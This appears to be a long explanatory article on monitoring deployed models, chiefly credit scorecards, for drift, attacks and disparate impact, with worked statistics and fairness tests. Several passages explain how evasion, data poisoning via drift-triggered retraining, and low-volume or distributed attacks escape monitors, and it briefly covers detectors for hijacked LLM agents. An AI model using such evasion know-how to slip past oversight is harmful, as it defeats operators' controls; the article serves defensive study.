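# Monitoring deployed AI models for attacks and disparate impact, and securing model artifacts

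## Drift monitoring and the 2019 proposal to watch for attacks

Model monitoring means collecting and analysing data from a machine-learning model in use to check whether it still works as its developers intended. A deployed model is a trained model that answers real requests, such as a bank's credit scorecard or a large language model that a company sells through an interface. Operators have mostly monitored for incoming data that no longer resemble the training data. Since 2019, some practitioners have argued that operators should also look for attacks on the model and for groups who fare worse under its decisions, and should guard the model's files, code, data and records as valuable property.

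### One request through a credit model

Suppose a person applies for a loan on a bank's website. The bank's software checks the form for missing or impossible values, adds the applicant's credit bureau record, and sorts each attribute, such as income or the number of recent credit enquiries, into a band. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes the next steps for credit scorecards. Each band is worth a number of points, which add up to a credit score, and the model (commonly a logistic regression) converts the score into a probability of default. Default usually means three missed payments in twelve months, and probabilities between 1% and 10% are common. The bank uses the probability to decide whether to lend and at what price. It then logs the inputs, model version, score and decision, and can later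 add whether the borrower repaid.

An operator can monitor any point along this path. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, divides the path into layers. In the preprocessing layer, an operator can check for missing fields, stale records and shifts in the distribution of each attribute. The inference layer runs from the prepared input to the model's output, and there the operator can track the scores and their accuracy for different kinds of applicant. In the serving infrastructure, the operator can track speed, load and availability. In the application layer, where the bank acts on the score, the operator can look at approvals, complaints and the outcomes of protected groups. Most of the monitoring in the review is in the inference layer, and no source covers the whole system. This makes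 diagnosis hard because a fault in one layer tends to show up in another. For example, an operator who monitors only the inference layer could mistake a broken bureau feed for a sudden wave of riskier applicants.

### Why drift became the usual thing to monitor

Input drift is a change over time in the distribution of the data a deployed model receives, as when a bank that used to lend to salaried workers starts attracting students. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, as when applicants with the same attributes start to default more or less often than before. In probability notation, input drift is a change in P(X) and concept drift is a change in P(y|X). Usage varies, though. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" for a change in either distribution, while the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) records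 the narrower usage and also the terms "virtual drift" for a change in the inputs and "real drift" for a change in the relation.

One event can cause both kinds of drift. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. A new lender enters the market and checks the whole population's credit for its own marketing. Every applicant now has an extra enquiry on file, which shifts the model's inputs. An enquiry also no longer indicates the same risk as it did when the bank built the model, since nobody has become a worse borrower.

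Concept drift directly reduces a model's accuracy, but an operator cannot measure it until outcomes arrive, which happens slowly in lending. A bank that takes on 100 customers with an average predicted default rate of 5% should expect five defaults, but it has to wait twelve months to count them. The inputs are available as soon as the applicant submits the form, so banks compare the attributes of current customers with those of the customers in the development data. One measure for this, the population stability index, has become close to an industry standard. Drift is also a concern because scorecards commonly stay in use for three years and sometimes for more than five, according to a *Comment* on credit scoring written in reply to David Hand's essay *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*. Their training data are always retrospective, so the population may have drifted before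 a scorecard is deployed.

Outcomes also arrive late outside banking. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists missing ground truth among the barriers to monitoring AI systems generally. It places drift under "functionality" and attacks under "security", two of its six categories of monitoring. US bank regulators still describe ongoing monitoring in the older terms. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes it as checking whether a model performs as expected given changes in products, exposures, activities, clients, data relevance or market conditions, a list that does not include attackers.

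### The main attacks

Adversarial activity is the deliberate use of a model, or interference with it, to cause errors, copy the model, extract its data or obtain help it is forbidden to give. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of NIST's taxonomy of such attacks, classifies them by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by when they occur in the model's life.

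In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input so that the deployed model gives the answer they want. A loan applicant might adjust a declared income or job title in small steps until the score crosses the threshold. With recent techniques, an attacker who can only send queries and read the answers typically succeeds in fewer than 1,000 attempts.

Data poisoning alters training data to change how the trained model behaves. The attacker may want to degrade the whole model, change the result for a few chosen cases, or plant a backdoor, a pattern that produces a chosen answer whenever it appears in an input. Retraining a model to keep up with drift can give attackers a chance to do this. Vassilev and colleagues describe attack detectors for industrial plants that operators retrain on recent data to keep up with drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining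 can train such a detector to ignore a real attack later.

Model extraction is copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers. The copy can be useful even if it is inexact, and it is often a step towards another attack, because the attacker can use it to practise evading the original model in private. Membership inference is working out whether a particular record was in the training data. That alone can breach privacy, for instance when everyone in the data had a rare disease.

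The taxonomy has no separate class for impersonation or for tampering with scoring code. An impersonator copies the details of a person or company that the model favours and submits them as their own. NIST lists the nearest cases under evasion. In the second half of 2020 ID.me, a face-recognition service that US state workforce agencies used to verify identities, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Tampering with scoring code means changing the program that turns an input into a score, so that it treats certain inputs specially. The closest entries in the taxonomy are "source code control", an attacker's ability to alter the algorithm's code or the libraries it depends on, and supply-chain poisoning, where malicious code arrives inside a supplier's component. Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional intrusions to general cybersecurity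 taxonomies, which probably explains the gap.

### Hall's argument

In 2019, Patrick Hall, then a senior director at the software company H2O.ai, argued for monitoring models for attacks in *Proposals for model vulnerability and security*, an article published by O'Reilly. He was writing about linear and tree-based predictive models trained on fixed data sets, and he told readers that he was not a security expert. He started from drift, the loss of accuracy that occurs as the world changes after a model is trained. Practitioners already knew about drift, and most monitoring existed to catch it. Hall thought operators should design monitoring to catch attacks as well, including attacks that exploit weaknesses they had found by attacking their own models.

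In Hall's opinion, operators should also check models for disparate impact in real time. Disparate impact is a substantially lower rate of favourable decisions for one protected group than for another, whatever the intent. Hall granted that this is not always a security matter, but some of the attacks he listed can cause it. Someone who poisons the training data, or secretly adds a rule to the scoring code, can deliberately make a model refuse loans to a chosen group. A sudden fall in that group's approvals might be the first sign of the attack.

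Hall's last recommendation was that model artifacts be "managed, versioned, and audited for security like the valuable commercial assets they are", with version control for production scoring code in particular. An artifact is anything needed to build, run or explain a model: weights, code, data, configuration, versions, metadata and documentation. Securing artifacts also matters for monitoring, because nearly every monitor he proposed compares live behaviour with a stored record of normal behaviour, and an insider who can rewrite that record can keep the monitor from detecting an attack.

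Two other publications gave similar advice that year. *Warning Signs* (Stalla-Bourdillon, Leong and colleagues, 2019), which Hall co-wrote, recommends model documentation of the kind long customary in credit scoring. This documentation lists the people who trained the model, the location and properties of the training data, the test results and the monitoring plan. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) tells security reviewers to ask whether they could trace a problem in the data back to when it entered the data set, and whether they could return to an earlier version of the model.

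### The monitors he proposed

Activation analysis compares how often each internal part of a model fires on live requests with how often it fired in training. A decision tree uses a series of questions to sort each row of data into an end point called a leaf, and all the rows in a leaf get the same prediction. The operator compares the share of training rows that fell into each leaf with the share of live rows that do. In an example Hall credits to a colleague, a leaf in a random forest (a model that combines many trees) holds 0.1% of the training data but receives 75% of the rows scored in one hour. For a neural network, the operator compares the average activation of each neuron instead.

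An attacker who found one winning profile and kept reusing it would leave a trace like this. So would a marketing campaign aimed at a narrow group, or a faulty web form that put the same default value into every application. An attacker who sent a single well-crafted row would barely show up. The method is drift monitoring applied inside the model, and someone still has to find the cause of an alarm.

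Hall's second idea was to run a trusted benchmark model alongside the deployed one. The benchmark should be simple enough for people to see how it reaches each prediction, or come from a data source and pipeline that the operator trusts. Both models score every new row. If their predictions differ too much, the operator uses the benchmark's prediction or sends the case to a person, and records the incident. Hall hoped this would expose poisoning, tampered code and evasion, provided the benchmark stayed secure and unchanged. Marshall and colleagues similarly suggested raising an alert when classifiers disagree strongly, especially if the requests come from one user or a small group.

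It is hard to decide how much disagreement is too much, because a bank buys a complex model precisely so that it will sometimes disagree with a simple one. Some evasion attacks will also pass both models without causing any disagreement. Vassilev and colleagues report that inputs crafted to fool one model often fool others, apparently because different models learn overlapping decision boundaries. Human review of doubtful cases catches some attacks. Vassilev and colleagues cite a commercial detector of phishing pages whose operators passed uncertain inputs to analysts. Researchers identified 100 of 4,600 such inputs, about 2%, as adversarial. The attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping and blurring rather than mathematical optimisation.

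Hall proposed screening for near-duplicates to detect impersonation. The system counts how many similar rows it receives within some period, and the operator acts when the count grows too high. Rows with many columns are hard to compare directly, so he suggested compressing them first, for example with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reduce its input to a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. To detect membership inference, he proposed a related check that records any live row identical or extremely close to a row from the development data. Near-duplicate screening is an early sketch of a stateful detector, a monitor that compares each request with previous ones instead of evaluating it alone.

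The duplicate count can also become an input to the model, in a column Hall called *num_similar_queries*. The column may be useless when the operator first trains the model, but the system fills it in at scoring time and could send any request with a count above zero to a person. At the next retraining, the operator could teach the model to give rows with high counts an unfavourable result. This looks risky for lending, because honest people resubmit forms and request a quote several times, and a malicious person could lower someone else's chances by filing copies of that person's application.

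The broadest monitor is an autoencoder trained on the whole system's operating statistics, such as the number of predictions in a given period, response times, processor, memory and disk load, and the number of simultaneous users. Because it has learned to reconstruct normal readings, it reconstructs abnormal ones badly, and a large error triggers an alarm. Hall said that such an alarm would only hint that something was wrong and that tracing the fault would take further work. He also suggested using autoencoders on individual rows of data to catch strange combinations of values and to refuse predictions on random data, because an attacker can use those predictions to build a copy of the model. A simple check for impossible values would defeat his example of tampered code, a rule that grants a favourable result to an applicant aged 0 with 99 years at the same address.

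Hall called these ideas brainstorming and hoped they would start a discussion between security experts and people who build models. He tested none of them. The article gives no detection or false-positive rates, and its example of a leaf with 75% of the traffic is hypothetical. Much of the field also lacks formal evaluation. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offer none, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluate monitoring in live production. Detectors of crafted inputs have performed poorly in tests against attackers who adapt. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner that got past ten detection methods, and a later result that detecting such inputs is as difficult as building a model that withstands them.

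## What drift statistics can and cannot show about an attack

A few lines of algebra show how large an attack must be before it affects the statistics that banks already use to track drift.

### The two standard statistics

Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the population stability index (PSI) to a 1994 book by Edward Lewis. An analyst sorts the values of an attribute, such as income, into bins. If qⱼ is the share of the development data in bin j, and pⱼ is the share of recent live data in the same bin, then

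PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the bins. A bin adds nothing if its share has stayed the same and a positive amount otherwise, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Lewis advised taking no action below 0.1, investigating between 0.1 and 0.25, and considering a new model above 0.25.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic compares running totals. Let Pⱼ be the share of live data in bins 1 to j, and Qⱼ the same share for the development data. Then

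KS = max |Pⱼ − Qⱼ|

which is the largest gap between the two totals at any point on the scale. The analyst compares this gap with a critical value that chance alone would exceed in only 5% of samples. For n live rows and a fixed reference distribution, the critical value is about 1.36/√n. (This formula assumes continuous data and is somewhat conservative for bins.) The statistic also assumes that the bins have an order, so it does not suit an attribute such as whether a customer applied in a branch, online or by phone.

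Lewis's levels don't adjust for sample size, which makes them unreliable for small batches. When nothing has changed, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than the number of bins. With ten bins, PSI therefore averages about 9/n by chance, which is 0.18 for 50 rows. In simulations with ten equal bins and no change, Potgieter and colleagues found that PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of 50-row samples. With a moderate shift, PSI reached 0.25 in 55% of 50-row samples but only 0.03% of 500-row samples.

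*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) found the same problem in a simulation of 30 days of monitoring on census data. Every daily batch came from the reference data, so every alarm was false. With an alert level of 0.2, PSI raised alarms on all 30 days when batches had 50 rows, on 29 days with 100 rows, and on fewer than two days with 200. The KS test raised alarms on 0.4 days or fewer on average. A 5% test should raise false alarms on one or two days in 30 by chance, and the KS test probably raised fewer because tied values make it conservative.

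### The dilution bound

Suppose that a fraction e of live requests is hostile and that the rest come from the same distribution as before. Take any event A that a monitor could count, such as "income in the third band", "score above the cut-off" or "application approved". Let N(A) be the probability of the event in normal traffic and H(A) its probability in hostile traffic. Its probability in the live mixture is

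L(A) = (1 − e) N(A) + e H(A)

and subtracting N(A) from both sides gives

L(A) − N(A) = e [H(A) − N(A)].

The bracket is the difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1, and the probability of the event can change by at most e. An attack that makes up 0.5% of traffic therefore cannot shift any bin's share, approval rate or other frequency by more than half a percentage point, however the attacker designs the requests.

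The bound applies directly to the KS statistic, because every running total is the probability of an event. It does not cap PSI in the same way, because PSI also depends on the ratio pⱼ/qⱼ. This ratio can be very large for a bin that was nearly empty during development, and PSI becomes infinite if the bin was empty.

The bound also gives the minimum share of traffic that must have changed to produce a given shift. For Hall's nearly empty leaf to receive 75% of one hour's rows, about three-quarters of that hour's traffic must have changed, so his example describes a flood.

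### An attack on one bin out of ten

Suppose an attribute has ten bins that each hold 10% of the development data, and all the hostile requests land in one of them. The share of that bin rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.9e, and the share of each of the other nine falls to 0.1 − 0.1e. The bin under attack contributes 0.9e ln(1 + 9e) to PSI, and the other nine together contribute −0.9e ln(1 − e). Adding these gives

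PSI = 0.9e ln((1 + 9e) / (1 − e)).

For small attacks, PSI is close to 9e², so an attacker who halves their traffic reduces it by about three-quarters. The KS gap is 0.9e if the bin is at either end of the scale and about 0.5e if it is in the middle.

| Hostile share of traffic | PSI | KS gap (bin at the end of the scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0002 | 0.0045 |
| 1% | 0.0009 | 0.009 |
| 5% | 0.019 | 0.045 |
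| 12.5% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 21% | 0.25 | 0.19 |

When an attacker sends 0.5% of requests, or 50 in 10,000, PSI is about 1/450 of Lewis's lower level of 0.1. This is less than the average PSI of 0.0009 that chance alone produces in a batch of 10,000. PSI reaches 0.1 only when the attacker sends about one request in eight.

The KS test does better with enough data. For 10,000 rows, its critical value is 0.0136, three times the gap that the attack causes, so the test misses the attack. For a million rows, the critical value is 0.00136, and the test clearly detects the attack. Some banks have this much data. According to du Pisanie and colleagues, a typical South African bank can easily score more than 10,000 customers a month for a new product, and the department that sets aside money for loan losses often rescores millions.

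With samples this large, though, the test also responds to changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a customer base that shifts from 50% men to 50.5%. With 100,000 rows, the KS test rejects the hypothesis of a stable population with a p-value of 0.15%. An analyst who investigated every such result would be looking for the attack among many trivial shifts in age, region and income.

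Statisticians have proposed measures that ignore trivial shifts. Potgieter and colleagues recommend testing whether any category has moved by more than a tolerance the bank chooses, for instance five percentage points. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest an average effect size with an alert level of 0.1. Both should make drift monitoring more useful for its original purpose, but they make it less sensitive to small attacks. The dilution bound implies that an attack whose share of the traffic is below the tolerance cannot move any category by more than the tolerance. In the ten-bin example, an attack with 0.5% of the traffic produces an average effect size of 0.003, far below the alert level.

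Experiments on images show the same dilution effect. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) altered 10%, 50% or all of the images in a test set and measured how often various methods detected the change. Their best method ran KS tests on the outputs of an image classifier. With 100 images, it detected 64% of the shifts that affected every image and 25% of those that affected 10%. With 10,000 images, the figures were 86% and 66%. The smallest share they tested was 20 times the share in the example above.

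### Grouping the same traffic

The dilution bound limits the absolute change in an event's probability, but a small attack can still make a rare event many times more frequent.

The 50 hostile requests among 10,000 in the earlier example might be near-copies of one another, with the same income band, job title, region and loan amount. If that combination occurs in one normal application out of 10,000, the analyst would expect one such row but find 51. The combination's share of requests would rise from 0.01% to 0.51%, which is within the bound, but chance could not plausibly explain the count. Stateful detectors rely on this kind of grouping by similarity.

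If the 50 requests all come from one account, the analyst can group by account instead. The whole group is then hostile, so e equals 1, and the KS gap is 0.9, above the critical value of about 0.19 for 50 rows. Even a group of five can be informative, because five unrelated requests would all land in the same one of ten equal bins only about once in 10,000 times.

However, honest requests from one account are often related. A broker who mostly serves retired teachers will send similar applications all year, so the operator needs to compare each account with its own history or with other brokers. An attacker can also send one request from each of 50 accounts, and coordinated accounts like these do appear in live services. Grouping requests by account would then not reveal the attack. The attacker can also vary the requests, which makes grouping by similarity less effective, so the operator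 has to group them by something that is hard for the attacker to change.

Early work shows how much it can help to test crafted inputs in groups. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) compared groups made up entirely of hostile inputs with normal data. It used the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between two samples with many attributes. For most attacks and data sets, the test detected groups of 50 hostile inputs in all 200 repetitions, and for some attacks groups of ten were enough. One attack, on a decision tree that reads handwritten digits, changed about one pixel per image, and the test missed it even with 500 inputs. The method also assumes that someone has already separated the hostile inputs from the rest, which is the hard part in practice. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that stronger,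 optimisation-based attacks defeat their approach.

Operators can also use simpler groupings. In an undated post on the engineering blog of the digital bank Nubank, Felipe Almeida advises monitoring each attribute's extreme percentiles as well as its average, and plotting each customer segment separately. In one of his examples, the reported age of web users jumps, but the overall average hardly moves because most users are on mobile. *DriftGuard* (2026) applies a similar idea to moderating toxic text, using separate signals for harmful kinds of content alongside a measure of overall drift.

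Almeida also recommends basing alerts on decisions. One suggested rule raises an alarm if the denial rate for card purchases over six hours is more than 20% below its level a week earlier. Suppose a bank normally denies 2% of purchases, and one gang's attempts make up a quarter of these denials, or 0.5% of all purchases. If the gang finds a way past the model, the denial rate falls to 1.5%, a relative drop of 25%, which triggers the alarm. PSI could not detect an attack with the same 0.5% share of traffic. The rule detects this one because denials are rare and the gang used to account for many of them. It would not detect a new gang whose purchases the model had always approved.

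### Adversarial drift

Attackers not only add hostile requests to normal traffic but also change their behaviour as they learn, which is a form of drift. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, describe three ways this drift differs from ordinary drift.

Adversarial drift comes only from the malicious class. Fraudsters change their behavior while honest customers carry on as before, whereas a recession would affect everyone. The drift also depends on the deployed model, because attackers probe that model to find out what it accepts. If the bank had used another model, they would have changed their behavior differently. Finally, attackers make these changes to defeat the model, so a change in fraudsters' habits that leaves the model just as accurate does not count as adversarial drift.

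Sethi and Kantardzic simulate this with an attacker who can only submit inputs and see the decisions. The attacker starts from one example, submits variations on it over an expanding range, and keeps those the model accepts as legitimate. The attacker then blends the accepted inputs and adds small random changes to produce a large, varied set of attacks, all in regions where the model was already weak. Sethi and Kantardzic conclude that designers have some control over where future attacks will appear through their choice of model.

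Sethi and Kantardzic also discuss an attacker who knows the training data well enough to imitate honest inputs perfectly. The malicious inputs then overlap with the honest ones, so retraining on the same attributes cannot separate them. The defender has to find new attributes, which takes a lot of manual work. Sethi and Kantardzic would therefore accept a model that is slightly easier to evade if it makes attacks easier to detect and recover from.

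Their distinction is helpful for understanding an attack, but a drift monitor cannot apply it directly. An operator has to know which requests were malicious to tell whether only the malicious class has changed, and needs outcomes to tell whether accuracy has fallen. Card fraud, for example, usually comes to light days or weeks later, when customers report purchases they did not make.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested what a monitor can detect before labels arrive. The experiment introduced known types of drift into about 590,000 card transactions and withheld the fraud labels for simulated periods of 30 to 180 days. Monitors that worked without labels detected every shift in the inputs, but never detected concept drift when the input distribution stayed the same. A better algorithm could not fix this, because a monitor that uses only inputs cannot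 detect a change that leaves their distribution the same. Fraudsters who copy the spending patterns of honest customers are trying to create this situation. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, proved that some drifts escape many commonly used detectors.

### What drift monitoring does catch

Drift monitoring is still useful because many serious faults affect most or all of the traffic. If a broken web form enters the same income for every applicant, e equals 1 for that attribute, and the KS test can detect the fault in a batch of just 50 rows. Rabanser and colleagues tested something like a crude flood, in which every image showed the same digit or object and some were also rotated or shifted. Their best method detected this every time with 20 or more images.

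Some poisoning also shows up as drift, particularly if the attacker adds a large batch of unusual data. But Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, point out that existing detectors cannot distinguish a real change from one that an attacker has faked. This is dangerous if the system responds automatically. Drift detectors often have a warning level, at which the system starts to store recent data and train a new model on it, and a higher level, at which the new model replaces the old one. An attacker who injects enough false data to reach both levels gets the system to adopt a model trained on that data. Quarantining the data until someone examines it would prevent this, but would also slow the response to genuine drift.

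An alarm also does not show whether the change matters. Rabanser and colleagues' tests flagged a difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, a real difference that did not harm the classifier. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) describes a monitor for systems that detect faked speech. It raised alerts on both fake and genuine recordings, probably because audio compression and recording conditions had changed. Such alerts are weak evidence of an attack, but they are still useful because the monitor stops the system from automatically judging recordings unlike those it was trained on.

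### Why most alarms are false

Monitoring individual accounts is also difficult because attackers are rare. Suppose that 100 out of a million accounts belong to attackers, and that a monitor detects 90% of them with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 90 attacker accounts, but also about 1,000 of the 999,900 honest ones. Only about 8% of the flagged accounts belong to attackers.

In general, if p is the share of attackers, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

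P(attacker | alarm) = dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

Raising the detection rate hardly helps. A monitor that caught all 100 attackers would still raise 1,000 false alarms, so 9% of its alarms would be true. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% while keeping the detection rate at 90% would produce 90 true alarms and 100 false ones. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about computer networks and concludes that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector.

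The problem is just as severe for newer systems. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) evaluates monitors for language models that carry out tasks and may come under an attacker's control. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it would give a random attack a higher score than a random harmless case about 88% of the time. When 2% of cases were attacks and the threshold was set to catch about 80% of them, the detector raised 12.2 false alarms for each true one. If only 0.1% of cases were attacks, 0.4% of its alarms would be true. It also flagged 39% of difficult harmless cases, compared with 12% of ordinary ones. Another detector, which uses word frequencies, did much better, and more than half of its alarms were true when 2% of cases were attacks.

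Benchmarks can hide this problem because they usually contain far more attacks than live traffic. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) therefore sets the alarm threshold using only harmless traffic, so the false-positive rate stays the same however common misuse is. An operator can choose that rate based on how many cases people have time to review.

*Learn to Adapt* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2022) estimates that labelling about 100 web samples, or 0.01% of a daily stream of a million, takes eight hours of continuous work. At that pace, one analyst would need about 11 working days to review the 1,090 alarms in the example. A second check with the same error rates would reduce them to 81 true alarms and one false one if its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's. The mistakes probably would not be independent, because an honest account that triggers one monitor, such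 as the broker's, is likely to trigger another.

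## Testing for disparate impact while decisions are being made

An operator who checks for disparate impact in real time, as Hall proposed, needs a measure of disparity and a test that stays reliable when someone looks at the result every day.

### The four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get the favourable decision. Its selection-rate ratio, also called the impact ratio, is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a bank approves 40% of applicants from one group and 30% from another, the second group's ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75.

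Under the four-fifths rule, US federal enforcement agencies have generally regarded a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits* that the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination, and that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has called it "merely a rule of thumb". Regulators wrote the rule for hiring, but the arithmetic is the same for loans.

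The ratio does not account for chance. If the bank has seen only 20 applicants from each group and approved eight from the first and six from the second, the ratio is again 0.75, but one more approval in the second group would raise it to 0.875. The operator therefore needs a statistical test as well.

### Why repeating an ordinary test produces false alarms

Suppose both groups have the same approval rate, and an analyst runs an ordinary significance test at the 5% level on each day's applications. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

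The analyst could instead test all the data collected so far each time. Successive tests then share most of their data, so false alarms accumulate more slowly. The chance of at least one false alarm is still about 19% after ten equally spaced tests and 32% after fifty, and it approaches 100% if the analyst never stops testing. The 5% guarantee holds only for a single test on a sample whose size the analyst fixed in advance.

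One remedy is to allow a smaller chance of a false alarm in each successive test. The analyst allows 2.5% in the first test, 1.25% in the second, and half the previous amount in each test after that. The total chance of a false alarm never exceeds 5%, but the tenth test is allowed only 0.005%, so a disparity that begins late is very hard to detect.

### A test that an operator can check at any time

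*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by turning the test into a series of bets. An imaginary gambler suspects that the model is biased and bets on its decisions before seeing them. If the model is fair, the gambler cannot expect to make money, so a large profit is evidence of bias. The method tests whether two groups have the same average outcome, or averages within a chosen distance of each other. A small change adapts it to the four-fifths rule.

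The operator pairs each applicant from the favoured group with one from the other group. Let A be 1 if the bank approves the first applicant and 0 if it refuses, and let B be the same for the second. The gambler starts with a stake of 1, and after each pair the operator multiplies the stake by

1 + k(0.8A − B)

where k is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the bets.

| Favoured group's applicant | Other group's applicant | Stake multiplied by | If k = 0.35 |
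|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | Refused | 1 + 0.8k | 1.28 |
| Approved | Approved | 1 − 0.2k | 0.93 |
| Refused | Approved | 1 − k | 0.65 |
| Refused | Refused | 1 | 1 |

If the groups' approval rates are a and b, the average multiplier is 1 + k(0.8a − b). A bank that meets the four-fifths rule has b ≥ 0.8a, so the average multiplier is at most 1 and the gambler cannot expect to profit. The operator raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20.

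A theorem called Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. If the gambler stops playing as soon as the stake reaches 20, the average final stake still cannot exceed 1, because no bet was favourable. If the stake reaches 20 with probability p, the runs that reach it contribute at least 20p to the average, so p can be at most 1/20. This limit applies to the whole run, however long it lasts, so the operator can check the stake after every pair without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

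### How quickly the test works

With independent pairs and the best constant k, the alarm takes about 5,500 pairs to trigger when approval rates are 40% and 30%, and about 140 when they are 40% and 20%. A bank that sees 100 pairs a day would detect the larger disparity in a day and a half and the smaller one in eight weeks. At ten pairs a day, detecting the smaller one would take a year and a half.

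The smaller disparity takes so long to detect because the rule would allow the bank to approve 32% of the second group, so the test has to distinguish 30% from 32%. In Chugg and colleagues' analysis, the waiting time grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance from the permitted limit. The larger disparity is 12 percentage points past the limit instead of two, and the test detects it about 39 times as fast. A test for equal rates, which multiplies the stake by 1 + k(A − B), would need only about 270 pairs to detect the smaller disparity.

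These figures assume that the operator knows the best k, which is about 0.055 for the smaller disparity and 0.35 for the larger one. If the operator used 0.055 for the larger disparity, the test would need about 490 pairs instead of 140. Using 0.35 for the smaller disparity would be worse, because the stake would tend to shrink even though the disparity exists. Chugg and colleagues therefore adjust the bet after each observation, using only past results.

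Chugg and colleagues compared their betting method with permutation tests, which repeatedly shuffle the group labels to see how large a gap chance can produce. They used data on credit defaults, the US census and health insurance, and trained models that treated the groups unequally. In the credit data, the groups' average outcomes differed by about 0.03. Repeated permutation tests without a correction were occasionally faster than betting, but only with false-positive rates above 50%. Permutation tests that divided the allowed error among the repeated tests were usually slower than betting. In another experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, and betting again gave the better combination of speed and false-positive rate.

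### Monitors that estimate the disparity

The betting test gives only an alarm, whereas a runtime monitor gives a running estimate of the disparity with a margin of error. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) explains what such monitors can guarantee. The operator can find the disparity in past decisions by counting them, without any statistics. Inferring the policy behind those decisions or predicting future ones is harder. No monitor can do either in every possible environment, because a model might treat a group well for any number of decisions and then start refusing everyone in it.

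Cano and colleagues distinguish pointwise from uniform guarantees. With a pointwise guarantee of 95%, the monitor's interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at any given time. But if the monitor runs forever, its interval will almost surely miss the true value at some point, much as the daily significance test eventually gives a wrong result. With a uniform guarantee of 95%, there is at least a 95% chance that the interval contains the true value throughout the run. Uniform intervals are wider, but they suit an operator who watches continuously and reacts to the first alarm.

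*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors of both kinds for systems that behave like a Markov chain, a process in which the next event depends only on the current state. In its lending example, an applicant arrives, the bank approves or refuses the loan, and an approved applicant repays or defaults. The monitor is not given any of the probabilities. If every state is observable, the method requires only that the process keeps returning to each state and that the probabilities stay fixed.

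In simulations of lending and college admissions, the monitors' estimates centred on the true values, and each update took 13 to 54 microseconds. The results were much worse when some states were hidden. In that case the monitor also needs an upper limit on the mixing time, which measures how long the process must run before its starting state has little effect on its current state. For a lending model with 171 hidden states, the limit was about 170,000 steps. The monitor would have needed about a trillion observations to estimate the difference in approval rates to within 0.1. After 700 million steps, its interval still covered every possible value.

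*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same group, deals with decisions that change the people they affect. A borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default, so a lending policy can widen or narrow the gap between two groups over time. The monitor estimates the current gap in average scores. To do this, it subtracts the known changes so far from each observed score to estimate each group's starting average, then adds the changes back.

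This method requires the monitor to know how much each event changes the group's average, but not the bank's policy or who will repay. In the simulation, each repayment raised a borrower's score by one point and each default lowered it by one. Real scores also depend on other lenders, so a bank would struggle to meet this condition. The guarantee is pointwise, meaning that it applies to each moment separately rather than to the whole run. The monitor tracked the true gap closely under two simulated policies, one that maximised the bank's reward and another that also gave creditworthy applicants in both groups an equal chance of a loan. The reward-maximising policy was fairer in the long run by this measure. Loans to weaker applicants in the disadvantaged group can lead to more defaults, which lower the group's average score.

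### Monitoring streams of events

*Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) builds a fairness monitor in RTLola, a language for writing rules about data as they arrive. The monitor groups events by person, waits for any later events that the fairness measure requires, and updates the rates for each group. It raises an alarm when the gap between groups exceeds a threshold.

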